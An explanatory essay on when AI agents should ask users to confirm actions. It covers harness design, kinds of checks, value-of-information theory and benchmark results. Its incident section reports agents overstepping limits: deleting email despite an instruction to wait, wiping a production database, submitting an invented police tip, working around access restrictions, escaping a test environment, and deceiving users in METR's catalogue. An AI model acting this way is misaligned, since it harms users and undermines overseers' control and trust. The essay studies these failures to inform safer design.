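# When AI agents should ask their users to confirm, and how they should adapt to the answers

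## What it means for an agent to check with its user

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools that change files, accounts or other things in the world. Given one request, it can search for flights, buy a ticket, add the trip to a calendar and email the itinerary to a colleague. A check is any point where the agent stops to ask its user something or to show the user what it has done so far. The number and timing of checks depend partly on the developers' choices, partly on the user's instructions and settings, and partly on what the model decides as it works.

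Checking with the user takes their time and attention, but failing to check can lead to a wasted afternoon or a ticket nobody can use. Weighing these against each other is hard, partly because "asking the user" can mean several quite different things.

### How an agent works

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts. The model is the trained system that reads and produces text. The tools are the services it can use, such as an airline's booking site or an email account. The environment is where the agent runs, which determines what files and systems it can reach. The harness is the software around the model that runs the tools, keeps the context (the text the model reads at each step) and controls which actions need approval.

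These parts work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into the context and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and sends the updated context back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a message for the user, which may be a final report or a question.

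Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* explains that in this cycle the model only emits requests, and the harness carries them out. The model asks the user a question by writing one instead of its next tool request, so the question depends on the model treating something as worth asking. But the harness can hold back any request and ask the user about it first, however confident the model's reasoning looks.

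### Why an early mistake spreads

Suppose an employee asks her agent to book her trip to the London office for the planning meeting in March. Her calendar has two planning meetings that month, one in the week of 8 March and one in the week of 15 March. She means the later one, but the agent reads the earlier entry and continues with the task.

From then on, the agent treats the date in its context as settled. The flight search uses it, the hotel search uses the flight times, and the email to the London office uses both. The airline has seats, the hotel has rooms, and no tool returns an error. *SHIELDA* (2025), a framework for handling errors in agent workflows, gives a smaller example of the same problem, in which an image detector labels a tomato as an apple and the planning step then directs the wrong action without any signal of failure.

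*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes the general course of such errors. A retrieved statement introduces a false assumption, memory preserves it, another agent may reuse it, and eventually an action based on it changes an outside system. The paper also explains why the usual software safeguards help less than one would hope. Software can check that a stored item is intact, but the wrong date of 8 March would pass that check. Restoring the agent to an earlier saved state does not undo the ticket purchase. Because the model composes its requests afresh each time, a restarted agent may also buy a second ticket that ordinary safeguards against duplicates fail to recognise as a repeat.

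During a long task, the context can grow too long for the model to read at once, and the harness then replaces it with a summary. Detailed instructions from early in the conversation can be lost in the process, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for its coding agent. The agent may therefore no longer have an answer the user gave at the start when it needs it.

### Gaps, limits and actions that stay done

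The London request is an *underspecified task*, meaning that its instructions omit or leave ambiguous something the agent needs to do the task as the user intends, in this case the week. Most requests leave something out, and that alone is no reason to stop. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI expects its models to fill in details on their own in agentic work while keeping real-world side effects under control. Anthropic distinguishes gaps an agent can fill by looking something up from questions of preference or intent that only the user can answer. For example, the employer's limit on hotel rates is probably in an expense policy, but the agent would have to ask the employee which of two meetings they had in mind, because that isn't written down.

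*Scope* is what the user has authorised the agent to do, in words or by settings. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives a scope three elements: the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects the user accepts (money spent, data opened), and the occasions on which the agent must pause. In its example, an agent arranging a business trip to London proposes a return flight from San Francisco, three nights near Canary Wharf, a total budget of $4,000 and completion within 24 hours, then asks whether to go ahead before booking anything. If the user agrees and the agent then finds a much better hotel that brings the total to $4,300, it must ask again, even if the user would obviously be pleased. OpenAI states that its models do not yet fully meet the *Model Spec*.

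Permission settings can replace some checks with the user. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes options for connected apps that range from asking before every read or change, through reading freely but asking before changes, to approving low-risk actions automatically. But these settings specify which actions are allowed, not what the user wants from them. The employee may have authorised her agent to buy flights without telling it which week she wants to travel, so it could make an authorised purchase for the wrong week.

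An *irreversible action* is one whose effects nobody can undo, or only with great effort or expense, such as buying a non-refundable ticket. Reversibility depends partly on the setup. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can undo the edit, but as Anthropic notes, this does not work for databases, deployments or anything else on a remote system. Sometimes the agent can choose an action that is easier to undo. In another *Model Spec* example, a user asks the agent to get rid of old promotional emails, and the agent offers to archive them instead of deleting them. On the London trip, the agent could similarly have the airline hold a fare for a day, which would secure the price and give the user time to check the booking before the agent buys the ticket.

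### Six kinds of check on one trip

If the agent reads both calendar entries, it can ask which meeting the employee means. This is a *clarifying question*, a request for information the agent lacks. The agent initiates it, and answering takes the user a few seconds, though the interruption can be disruptive if it comes at a bad moment. The question can prevent any mistake the agent would have made by guessing, but it doesn't help if the agent hasn't noticed that it lacks information, as when it has read only the earlier entry. Questions can also come up partway through a task, such as when a hotel turns out to be full. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name that is instructed to try everything else before asking the user for help.

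With *plan approval*, the agent shows its intended steps before work begins, and the user accepts, edits or rejects them. Usually the harness starts this, because the developer built it in or the user switched on a planning mode. In Magentic-UI, the plan is a list of steps in ordinary language, and nothing runs until the user accepts it. Reading an itinerary takes longer than answering one question, but the user can catch errors the agent did not know to ask about. The employee, for example, will see "8 March" and know it is wrong. She can also add what she knows about how to do the job. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user buying a laptop charger who knows that only the manufacturer's site sells it, so a plan to search Amazon would waste effort. They argue for doing this early because execution can take anything from minutes to hours, and a misunderstanding is much easier to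 clear up beforehand. Plan approval cannot prevent mistakes in carrying out a good plan. It also doesn't help much if the plan is just "book flights for the planning meeting", with no date.

A *permission prompt* asks the user to allow or refuse one specific action before it runs, such as buying a non-refundable ticket. The harness issues the prompt, following a rule about which actions need one. Magentic-UI's rule depends on whether the action can be reversed. Its developers marked uploading a file as always irreversible, so the user must approve it; scrolling a page as never irreversible, so it runs without approval; and clicking a button as possibly irreversible, so another AI model judges whether to ask. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* describes a broader rule for an agent called Work, which stops to ask before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system.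 Each prompt takes only seconds to answer and can stop only the action it asks about, but a long task may produce dozens of them.

The design of the confirmation prompt affects which mistakes users catch. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* compares a plain confirm-or-reject button with a form in which the user can change the details. An employee asking for three days off sees in the form that her leave would begin on a Sunday and fixes the date before submitting. The form takes more effort to build and fill in than the button.

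At a *checkpoint* the agent pauses during the task so that the user can confirm that the work so far is right. The flights and the hotel are in place; before the agent arranges transfers and writes to London, are they correct? The agent or the harness starts it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, set this apart from an interruption, which the user starts, because a user can interrupt in time only if she happens to be watching. A checkpoint costs her a look at everything since the previous one and, if something is off, the work of finding where it went wrong. It comes too late to prevent the mistake itself. What it can prevent is the mistake spreading into the steps that follow. (In the Claude Code documentation "checkpoint" means a saved copy of files, which is a different thing.)

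In *review at the end*, the user checks the agent's work after it hands over its confirmations. She has the most to read at this point, and if the result looks odd, she may have to go back through a long record of actions. She can catch any mistake that shows in the result, but she can stop only those that have not yet taken effect, such as an error in an itinerary the agent has drafted but not sent.

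A *correction* is feedback that the user volunteers after the agent has acted, saying what was wrong or what to do instead. The user has to explain the problem and get the work redone. Users can make corrections before the agent finishes the task. In Claude Code, for example, a user can type a correction while the agent is working, and the model receives it once the tools already running have finished. A correction comes too late to prevent the mistake it is about, but it may prevent later ones if the agent remembers it. In "wrong week, and please never book me a flight before seven", only the second remark applies to later trips.

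### Why approving the ticket does not settle the dates

The agent that read only one calendar entry finds a good fare for the week of 8 March, and the harness asks the employee whether to buy a non-refundable ticket for £640. She looks at the price and the airline, both are fine, and she approves. Her answer is sincere and correct as a decision about whether the agent should spend the money, but nobody asked her whether the agent had understood the trip.

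The prompt may well have shown the date, and the Sunday example suggests that people can catch an error that way. But she would have to think to question the date herself, while her attention is on the price.

The *Model Spec* distinguishes misunderstanding a task from making an error in carrying it out. In its example of a misunderstanding, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the agent deletes all the files. Each deletion goes as the agent intended. This distinction partly explains why one kind of check does not replace another, as four possible mistakes on the London trip illustrate.

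| Mistake | Clarifying question | Plan approval | Permission prompt | Checkpoint after booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sees two meetings and is about to guess | Stops it | Stops it if the plan gives dates | Stops it only if the user rechecks the date | Too late for the ticket |
| The agent never sees the other meeting | No help: the agent has nothing to ask | Stops it if the plan gives dates | Stops it only if the user rechecks the date | Too late for the ticket |
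| Right week, but the hotel booking is a night short | No help | No help: the plan was right | Stops it if the prompt shows the nights | Finds it while a change is still possible |
| The agent emails London to move the meeting, which nobody asked for | No help | No help: the step was not in the plan | Stops it | Too late for the email |

All of this assumes, optimistically, that the user reads what she is shown and judges it correctly.

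### Asking too little and asking too much

An agent that asks too little acts on guesses. The user tends to discover a wrong guess late, after several actions have relied on it, as when the employee finds that the ticket, the hotel and the email to London are all for the wrong week. The harm depends heavily on what the agent did in the meantime. A wrong guess in a draft takes a minute to fix, but one that led to an irreversible action may cost the employee the fare.

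Developers cannot simply add checks to be safe, because asking too often causes its own problems. Zhou and colleagues point out that confirming every step can make the work as slow as doing it by hand, or slower. Anthropic similarly notes that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of its usefulness. OpenAI warns that confirmations for trivial actions could get users into the habit of approving everything, and this approval fatigue would weaken the prompts that matter.

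When booking a trip, an agent can ask unnecessary questions and still fail to ask a necessary one. It might ask the employee whether she wants an aisle seat, whether she wants breakfast and whether it may open the hotel's website, but never ask which week she is traveling. Someone who judged the agent by the number of questions it asked would wrongly conclude that it was careful.

### The kinds of evidence

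Incident reports can establish that an agent went beyond what its user allowed, and how, but not how often agents do so. Researchers can use formal models to calculate when a check is worth the interruption, but the results are only as reliable as the assumptions about error rates and how disruptive interruptions are. In tests of AI models, researchers can deliberately remove a detail from a task, so they know what the agent should have asked. Experiments with people can measure whether a person catches a planted mistake, though usually in short tasks with little at stake. Records of deployed agents cover real work on a large scale, but a logged approval does not show whether the user was right to give it. Experiments on learning from feedback can compare an agent's behaviour before and after its user corrects it.

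## Incidents and tests in which agents went beyond what users allowed

Capable agents still need human checks because they sometimes do things their users have not allowed, and occasionally things their users have just told them not to do. A few incidents are documented well enough to show how this happens. Researchers have also put agents into ambiguous or tempting situations thousands of times to measure how often it happens.

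### Three incidents

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email account. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but in her much bigger real inbox the agent began deleting messages without checking with her. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to her computer to shut it down. Poltorak, however, writes in *Understanding What Causes Autonomous AI Systems to Misbehave* that the agent only came close to deleting a batch of emails.

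The cause is uncertain too. SmarterArticles suggests that the instruction to wait was lost when the harness condensed the mail to fit the model's context, a known hazard of long tasks. When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it said that it did and that it had violated the rule. This reply is weak evidence either way, because her question had just put the rule back into the model's context.

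The PocketOS incident, also in 2026, did more damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that was reportedly working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The user meant it to stay there, but the instruction didn't say so. The agent deleted the live production database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on PocketOS. A permission prompt naming the production database would have given someone a chance to refuse. The paper also lists other irreversible actions on production systems by agents from Replit (the database deletion of July 2025), Google and Anthropic.

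The third incident happened on 18 July 2026, during one of Anthropic's own tests. Its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and included a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page described no perpetrator. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The test was automated, so nobody reviewed the tip before it was sent. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that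 the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, and then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other cases. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a token or fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of their own tool for fetching pages. Fortune reports that in another case a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction rather than stopping.

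### METR's catalogue

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 such cases in its public *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gave that number after OpenAI models left their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data.

METR's catalogue includes only cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention, and it leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR found 24 of the cases in public documents, 21 of them in the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models and 3 in an OpenAI blog post. Another 18 come from METR's own tests of what models can do, which produced more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating. After a quick review, METR picked the ones it found most interesting. Companies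 supplied the remaining two cases anonymously.

METR (2026) scores each case on two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope the user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox (a closed-off test environment) or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception measures the steps it took to avoid detection, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The top tier covers resistance to an active investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each case within its tier. In 25 of the 44 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

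Like other incident reports, the catalogue can't show how often agents overstep, because nobody knows how many tasks produced the 44 cases. Nearly half the cases come from Anthropic's system cards, so that share reflects what Anthropic chooses to publish as well as how its models behave. METR looks for agents that knowingly overstepped, so it might leave out cases where an agent made an honest wrong guess, which may be all that happened at PocketOS.

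### How often agents overstep in tests

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, also began with real incidents but turned them into repeatable tests. The researchers, at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill, gathered 44 cases (the match with METR's number is a coincidence) from forums, news reports, legal documents and research papers. They expanded these into 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure. The tasks cover ten areas, including travel, finance and healthcare.

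The researchers define authority separately for each task in an "authorization contract", which contains the user's instruction, the criteria for finishing the task, and a list of specific actions outside the assignment. In one task, the user asks the agent to find out why a program won't compile and lets it consult a forum. The agent posts a reply from the user's account, including sensitive code, and then reports the correct fix. It has completed the task but exceeded its authority, and the researchers score the two separately. An agent can exceed its authority without causing harm, for example by deleting a few promotional emails that nobody will miss when it was asked only to suggest deletions.

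The researchers designed each task so that the agent could take forbidden actions but did not need them to finish. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and refused any forbidden action it proposed, but did not mention the limits unless asked. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6% for the worst.

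Zhang and colleagues built each task around a pressure that might lead an agent astray, and everyday tasks presumably involve less of that pressure on average. Their results therefore can't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an overstep in one of them. The one-in-five figure may be too low in other respects, because they counted only the actions listed as oversteps for each task and stopped runs after about five minutes or 35 turns, too soon for problems that build up over a long task to appear. Repeating a task also gives an agent more chances to overstep. When they ran 30 of the tasks three times with each agent, 24.3% of the pairings of agent and task produced at least one overstep.

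In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when someone had planted malicious instructions. The ordinary pressures included a vague scope, an urgent-looking item next to the assigned one, and a forbidden shortcut that took fewer steps than the permitted route. Protecting agents from attackers would therefore leave much of the problem in place. Agents were also not reliably more careful when an overstep would do direct harm, such as losing money or exposing private data. In another 91 pairs, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs where doing so would cause such harm and in 20.8% of runs where it would not, a difference that could be due to chance.

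Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. Asking may not explain the difference. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked something, it asked every question after its first overstep, too late to prevent it. Cautious models may also ask more and overstep less, without one causing the other. Zhang and colleagues want studies with real users before anyone treats the link as causal.

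UnderSpecBench, the test in Ji and colleagues' paper, focuses on instructions that leave out information. It covers 69 kinds of routine work on software systems, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service. For each kind, the researchers kept everything else the same and wrote 32 versions of the instruction, which differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and how far a mistake would spread. The agents worked with confirmations switched off. A program compared the system before and after each run and recorded whether the agent had touched the wrong target or done something broader or more destructive than necessary.

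Across five combinations of model and harness, agents did one or the other in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. (The paper's headline range of 55.8% to 67.8% excludes runs in which the agent took no action.) The models were mostly small ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and most of the instructions were deliberately vague, so these figures don't predict how a strong model would handle a clear request. The differences between kinds of instruction are more useful. When the instruction named a unique target, agents hit a wrong target in 9.6% of the runs in which they acted. That rose to 75.1% when the instruction used a phrase, such as "the old one", that fitted several candidates. Agents acted about as often when the consequences were contained (65.5% of runs) as when the instruction placed the action on a shared or production system (64.0%).

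*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tests the simpler matter of whether agents ask for approval when the user has told them to. Its 516 tasks take place in simulated versions of nine everyday apps, and 102 of them depend only on confirmation. In one, the user tells the agent to order what her brother has asked for, but to check with her if the money he sent doesn't match the total. The best agent, built on Qwen 3.7 Max, finished the task and sought every required approval in 67.7% of cases. The six agents that worked by writing code each asked for about three quarters of the expected confirmations. It is less clear why they missed the rest. In a task like the brother's order, an agent may have forgotten the instruction, or it may never have compared the two amounts and so failed to detect the mismatch.

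### What a request for confirmation could have stopped

These failures have at least three causes, and a confirmation helps with each of them differently.

Sometimes the agent misreads the request. This seems to have happened in the PocketOS incident and in most of the UnderSpecBench cases where agents acted on the wrong target. The UnderSpecBench logs show agents inferring a plausible target from what they could see and acting on it. As with the two planning meetings, a clarifying question helps only if the agent notices that there is more than one possible target. Otherwise, the user has to catch the mistake from a permission prompt that names the target. The easiest remedy, as Ji and colleagues point out, is for the user to name the exact target in the original request.

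Sometimes the user has already told the agent to wait, and the agent loses or ignores the instruction. This happened with Yue's inbox, and probably with some of the missed approvals in AppWorld-UL. Telling the agent more firmly to ask is a poor remedy, because it can lose or ignore that instruction too. A rule in the harness that holds every deletion until the user approves it would have protected her email regardless of what the model remembered. A stop command that worked from her phone would also have helped.

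In other cases, including Anthropic's persistence cases and many in METR's catalogue, the agent judges the step justified. An agent that regards a workaround as part of the job is unlikely to ask about it. The harness can still hold the action back, but only if its rules cover every route to the same result, and persistent agents largely work by finding another route. The prompt should also show the action itself and not just the agent's account of it, given the five cases in which the agent could have fooled a user who looked closely. In these cases confirmation needs to be backed by restricted access, monitoring and better training. Anthropic is changing its training, and Bot Mutiny reports that the company has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

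The police tip is harder to classify. The instructions had a gap, and the model filled it with an invented memory. A rule to pause before submitting any form would have stopped the tip only if someone had been there to answer.

### Would better models make these checks unnecessary?

This objection is partly right. The choice of model matters, since GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 15.4% of runs in Zhang and colleagues' tests and GLM 5.3 in 23.7%. Developers may well bring the rate down further, and a model that checks its environment more carefully should mistake production for staging less often.

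But more capable agents have not overstepped less so far. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.3 all completed about 95% of the tasks but overstepped at different rates, and across all 24 combinations, completion and overstepping rates were uncorrelated. More reasoning did not reliably reduce overstepping either. With higher effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

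A highly capable model can also do more when it oversteps. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute gave to Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The setting was unusual, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often the model would overstep in ordinary office work.

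The more basic difficulty is that an agent needs some information that only the user has. Chen and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.5. On the confirmation tasks, it succeeded 58.8% of the time when it could ask the simulated user, 22.6% when the user refused to answer, and 76.5% when it had all the answers from the start. A better model might get closer to 76.5% by asking better questions, but not by searching the apps, because the answers aren't in them. An agent that doesn't know about a limit may also break it while appearing to work normally. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that when constraints were unclear or unstated, compliance fell by 73.0 percentage points while task completion barely changed.

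An agent can fill in other missing information by guessing correctly, but not permission. A good model might correctly predict that the user in OpenAI's London example would go over budget for the better hotel, but she still hasn't agreed to it. Zhang and colleagues argue that even a user who would have said yes loses something when the agent skips the question, because she has less control over what happens in her name and may have to answer for it at work. Most people would probably say she loses nothing when the agent deletes a promotional email, but that seems much less true when it overspends a budget. The user can widen the agent's scope in advance by giving it standing permission for the things she doesn't care about, so that it has fewer reasons to stop.

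## Theory: when a single question is worth asking

Standing permissions give an agent fewer reasons to stop, but it will still sometimes need information or permission that only the user can give. It then has to decide whether the need justifies an interruption. Decision theory provides a way to do this for missing information, though it is less useful for missing permission. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume for now that the user always answers correctly.

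### The basic rule

Suppose the agent has a best guess about what the user means, and the guess is right with probability p. Acting on a wrong guess costs L, and asking costs c. If the agent acts, its expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it asks, it pays c for certain and then does the right thing. It should therefore ask when

(1 − p)L > c

We can compare asking with guessing by measuring the losses from each in minutes of the user's time. Suppose a question takes the employee two minutes, including the time to get back to what she was doing, and the agent is 90% sure she means the week of 15 March. If the agent is only drafting a note about the trip, the wrong week might take ten minutes to fix. The expected loss from guessing is 0.1 × 10 = 1 minute, which is less than two, so the agent should go ahead. If the agent is about to buy a non-refundable ticket, a mistake might be as bad as losing 1,000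 minutes. The expected loss from guessing is then 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 minutes, so the agent should ask.

The agent is equally confident in both cases, so no fixed confidence threshold can get both right. With a threshold of 85%, it buys the ticket without asking, and with a threshold of 95%, it interrupts her over a draft. Rearranged, the rule is that the agent should act without asking when its confidence is above 1 − c/L, which is 80% for the draft and 99.8% for the ticket. If asking would do more harm than the mistake, the agent should never ask.

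### Act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft research system that helped people schedule meetings from their email. ("Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the software can take the lead.) When the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that she wanted to see her calendar or make an appointment. LookOut could then open the calendar, ask whether she wanted it, or do nothing.

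Horvitz assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to each combination of what the system does and what the user actually wants. The system then picks the action with the highest expected utility. The values below are invented but follow the pattern he describes.

| | She wants the calendar | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Open it | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If p is the probability that she wants the calendar, opening it has an expected utility of 1.0p + 0.2(1 − p), and the other two rows work the same way. To maximize expected utility, LookOut should do nothing when p is below 0.29, ask when p is between 0.29 and 0.86, and open the calendar when p is above 0.86.

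The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted calendar is more annoying, and lowering its utility from 0.2 to 0 raises the upper threshold from 86% to 89%. If questions become annoying enough, the middle range disappears and the system should only act or do nothing. LookOut let its users set either the utilities or the two thresholds directly.

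LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If a message didn't make the day clear, LookOut opened the calendar at the likely week and left the user to choose. An agent that holds a fare instead of buying the ticket does much the same.

### The value of information

LookOut had to estimate the probability of one goal, but an agent booking a trip may have to consider many possible intents, many actions and several questions. It can judge each question by its *value of information*, which is how much the answer is expected to improve the agent's decision. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

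*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory for language-model agents. The agent's belief b assigns a probability b(θ) to each possible user intent θ. The utility U(θ, a) measures how good action a is if the user's intent is θ. An action's expected utility is the average of U(θ, a) over all intents, weighted by their probabilities. V(b) is the highest expected utility of any available action, so it measures how well the agent can expect to do if it acts now without asking.

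For a possible question q, the agent considers each answer y that the user might give. It works out what it would believe after that answer, b_y, and how well it could then do, V(b_y). Averaging over the answers according to how likely they are, and subtracting what it could get without asking, gives

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent asks the question with the largest VoI(q) − c if that difference is positive, then updates its belief and repeats the calculation. It acts when the difference is not positive for any question.

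In a simpler version of the London trip, the employee could mean only one of two weeks. The agent assigns a 60% probability to the week of 15 March and 40% to the week of 8 March. It can buy a fixed ticket for either week, or a more expensive flexible ticket that she can change. The utilities are again invented.

| Action | She means 15 March | She means 8 March | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
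| Fixed ticket, week of 15 March | 100 | −300 | −60 |
| Fixed ticket, week of 8 March | −300 | 100 | −140 |
| Flexible ticket | 70 | 70 | 70 |

If the agent doesn't ask, its best choice is the flexible ticket, so V(b) = 70. If it asks which week she means, it can buy the right fixed ticket whatever she says, for a utility of 100. The question is worth 100 − 70 = 30, and asking lowers utility by only 2, so the agent should ask. If the airline sold no flexible tickets, V(b) would be −60 and the same question would be worth 160, because questions are more valuable when the agent has no safe option.

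An indirect question is worth less. Suppose the agent asks whether she will be at her own desk on 9 March. If she means the earlier week, she will certainly say no. If she means the later week, she is equally likely to say yes or no. A "yes", which has a probability of 0.3, tells the agent that she means the later week and gives a utility of 100. A "no" makes the earlier week more likely, at 57%, but the agent should still buy the flexible ticket, for a utility of 70. The question is therefore worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 70 − 70 = 9. Asking whether she wants an aisle seat is worth nothing here, since neither answer changes which ticket to buy.

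In theory VoI(q) is never negative, because an agent with accurate beliefs can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. The only reason not to ask is therefore the burden of asking. The basic rule is the special case where the action is either right, worth 0, or wrong, worth −L, which gives VoI(q) = (1 − p)L.

### How the rule did in tests

Dong and colleagues had language models do the calculation themselves. The model assigns probabilities to the possible intents, proposes questions with a fixed set of answers, predicts how the user would reply under each intent, and estimates the new probabilities after each reply. They tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing an animal from a list of 100, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, predicting which of three flights a user would prefer given her earlier choices, and shopping for a product from a request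 that left out some details.

The comparison methods included never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The value-of-information agent matched or beat the best-tuned of these in 18 of 20 conditions.

The stakes differed between the games, since a correct diagnosis earned ten points and a correct animal guess earned one. In one pair of games with a question cost of 0.05, an agent with a 90% confidence threshold stopped after nine medical questions with the wrong diagnosis, but asked 17 questions about an alpaca in the animal game. The value-of-information agent asked 13 medical questions and changed the diagnosis. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions, when it was only 55% confident but already right.

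With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the value-of-information agent scored 14.14 on the two games combined, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. (The score works out as ten animal games plus one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20.) An agent that used its full allowance of questions scored slightly higher, at 14.40, because choosing carefully when to stop gains little when the penalty is very small. At a penalty of 0.05, the value-of-information agent led with 9.07, against 8.30 for the best fixed number of questions.

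It did worse when the penalty for asking was high. With Gemini, at a penalty of 0.10 per question, it scored 1.38, compared with 2.28 for a confidence threshold. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. An agent that correctly estimates the value of its questions shouldn't, on average, do worse than one that never asks, so the model probably overestimated the value of the answers.

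### When the user can correct the result

So far, a wrong action has incurred the full L. But the user can often say what is wrong with the result and get it fixed, in which case acting also gives the agent information. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a method called REVOIR, which compares the value of asking with the value of acting. The value of acting includes what the agent could achieve on a second attempt, minus a penalty for the correction.

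To account for corrections, we can replace L in the simple model with K, what the user loses by having to notice the mistake, explain it and wait for a new version. The agent should ask first when (1 − p)K > c. If the employee can fix a draft by typing "wrong week", K might be three minutes. Even if the agent is only 50% sure of the week, going ahead takes an expected 1.5 minutes of her time and a question takes two, so the agent should write the draft and let her correct it. For the non-refundable ticket, a correction comes too late to recover the fare, so K is about as large as L and the agent should still ask. The case for acting first also depends on the user spotting the mistake.

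Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on ambiguous factual questions, using a simulated user with one meaning in mind. REVOIR treats long messages as a burden on the user. Running on Llama 3.1 8B with the most generous word allowance, it asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its answer was final. When the user could correct it, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about equally good. With the tightest allowance, the total of questions and corrections rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2. An agent that kept asking until its uncertainty fell below a threshold asked 3.9 questions when its answer was final and 9.9 when the user could correct it, although corrections made its questions less necessary.

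The differences in answer quality were small. With final answers, REVOIR scored between 0.54 and 0.55 out of 1, compared with 0.49 for answering straight away and 0.62 for a model that was given the correct answer. A method that generated 20 candidate responses at each step scored 0.56, but used more than three times as much computation. REVOIR's main advantage here is that it bothers the user less.

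The gains were larger in ADAPT, a simulated kitchen where the agent makes breakfast for someone with unstated preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences with about two questions per task. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 43–44% with nearly ten questions, and an agent that always asked satisfied 51–52% with 22. An agent that knew all the preferences from the start satisfied 65.5%.

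These kitchen results don't test the idea about corrections, because the agent's plan was final. They also depended on how the agent tracked its beliefs. The version that satisfied 56–59% of preferences saw example profiles of other users and estimated the probability of each preference separately. A version that had no examples and compared whole sets of preferences satisfied 33–36%, no better than an ordinary agent that didn't calculate the value of information.

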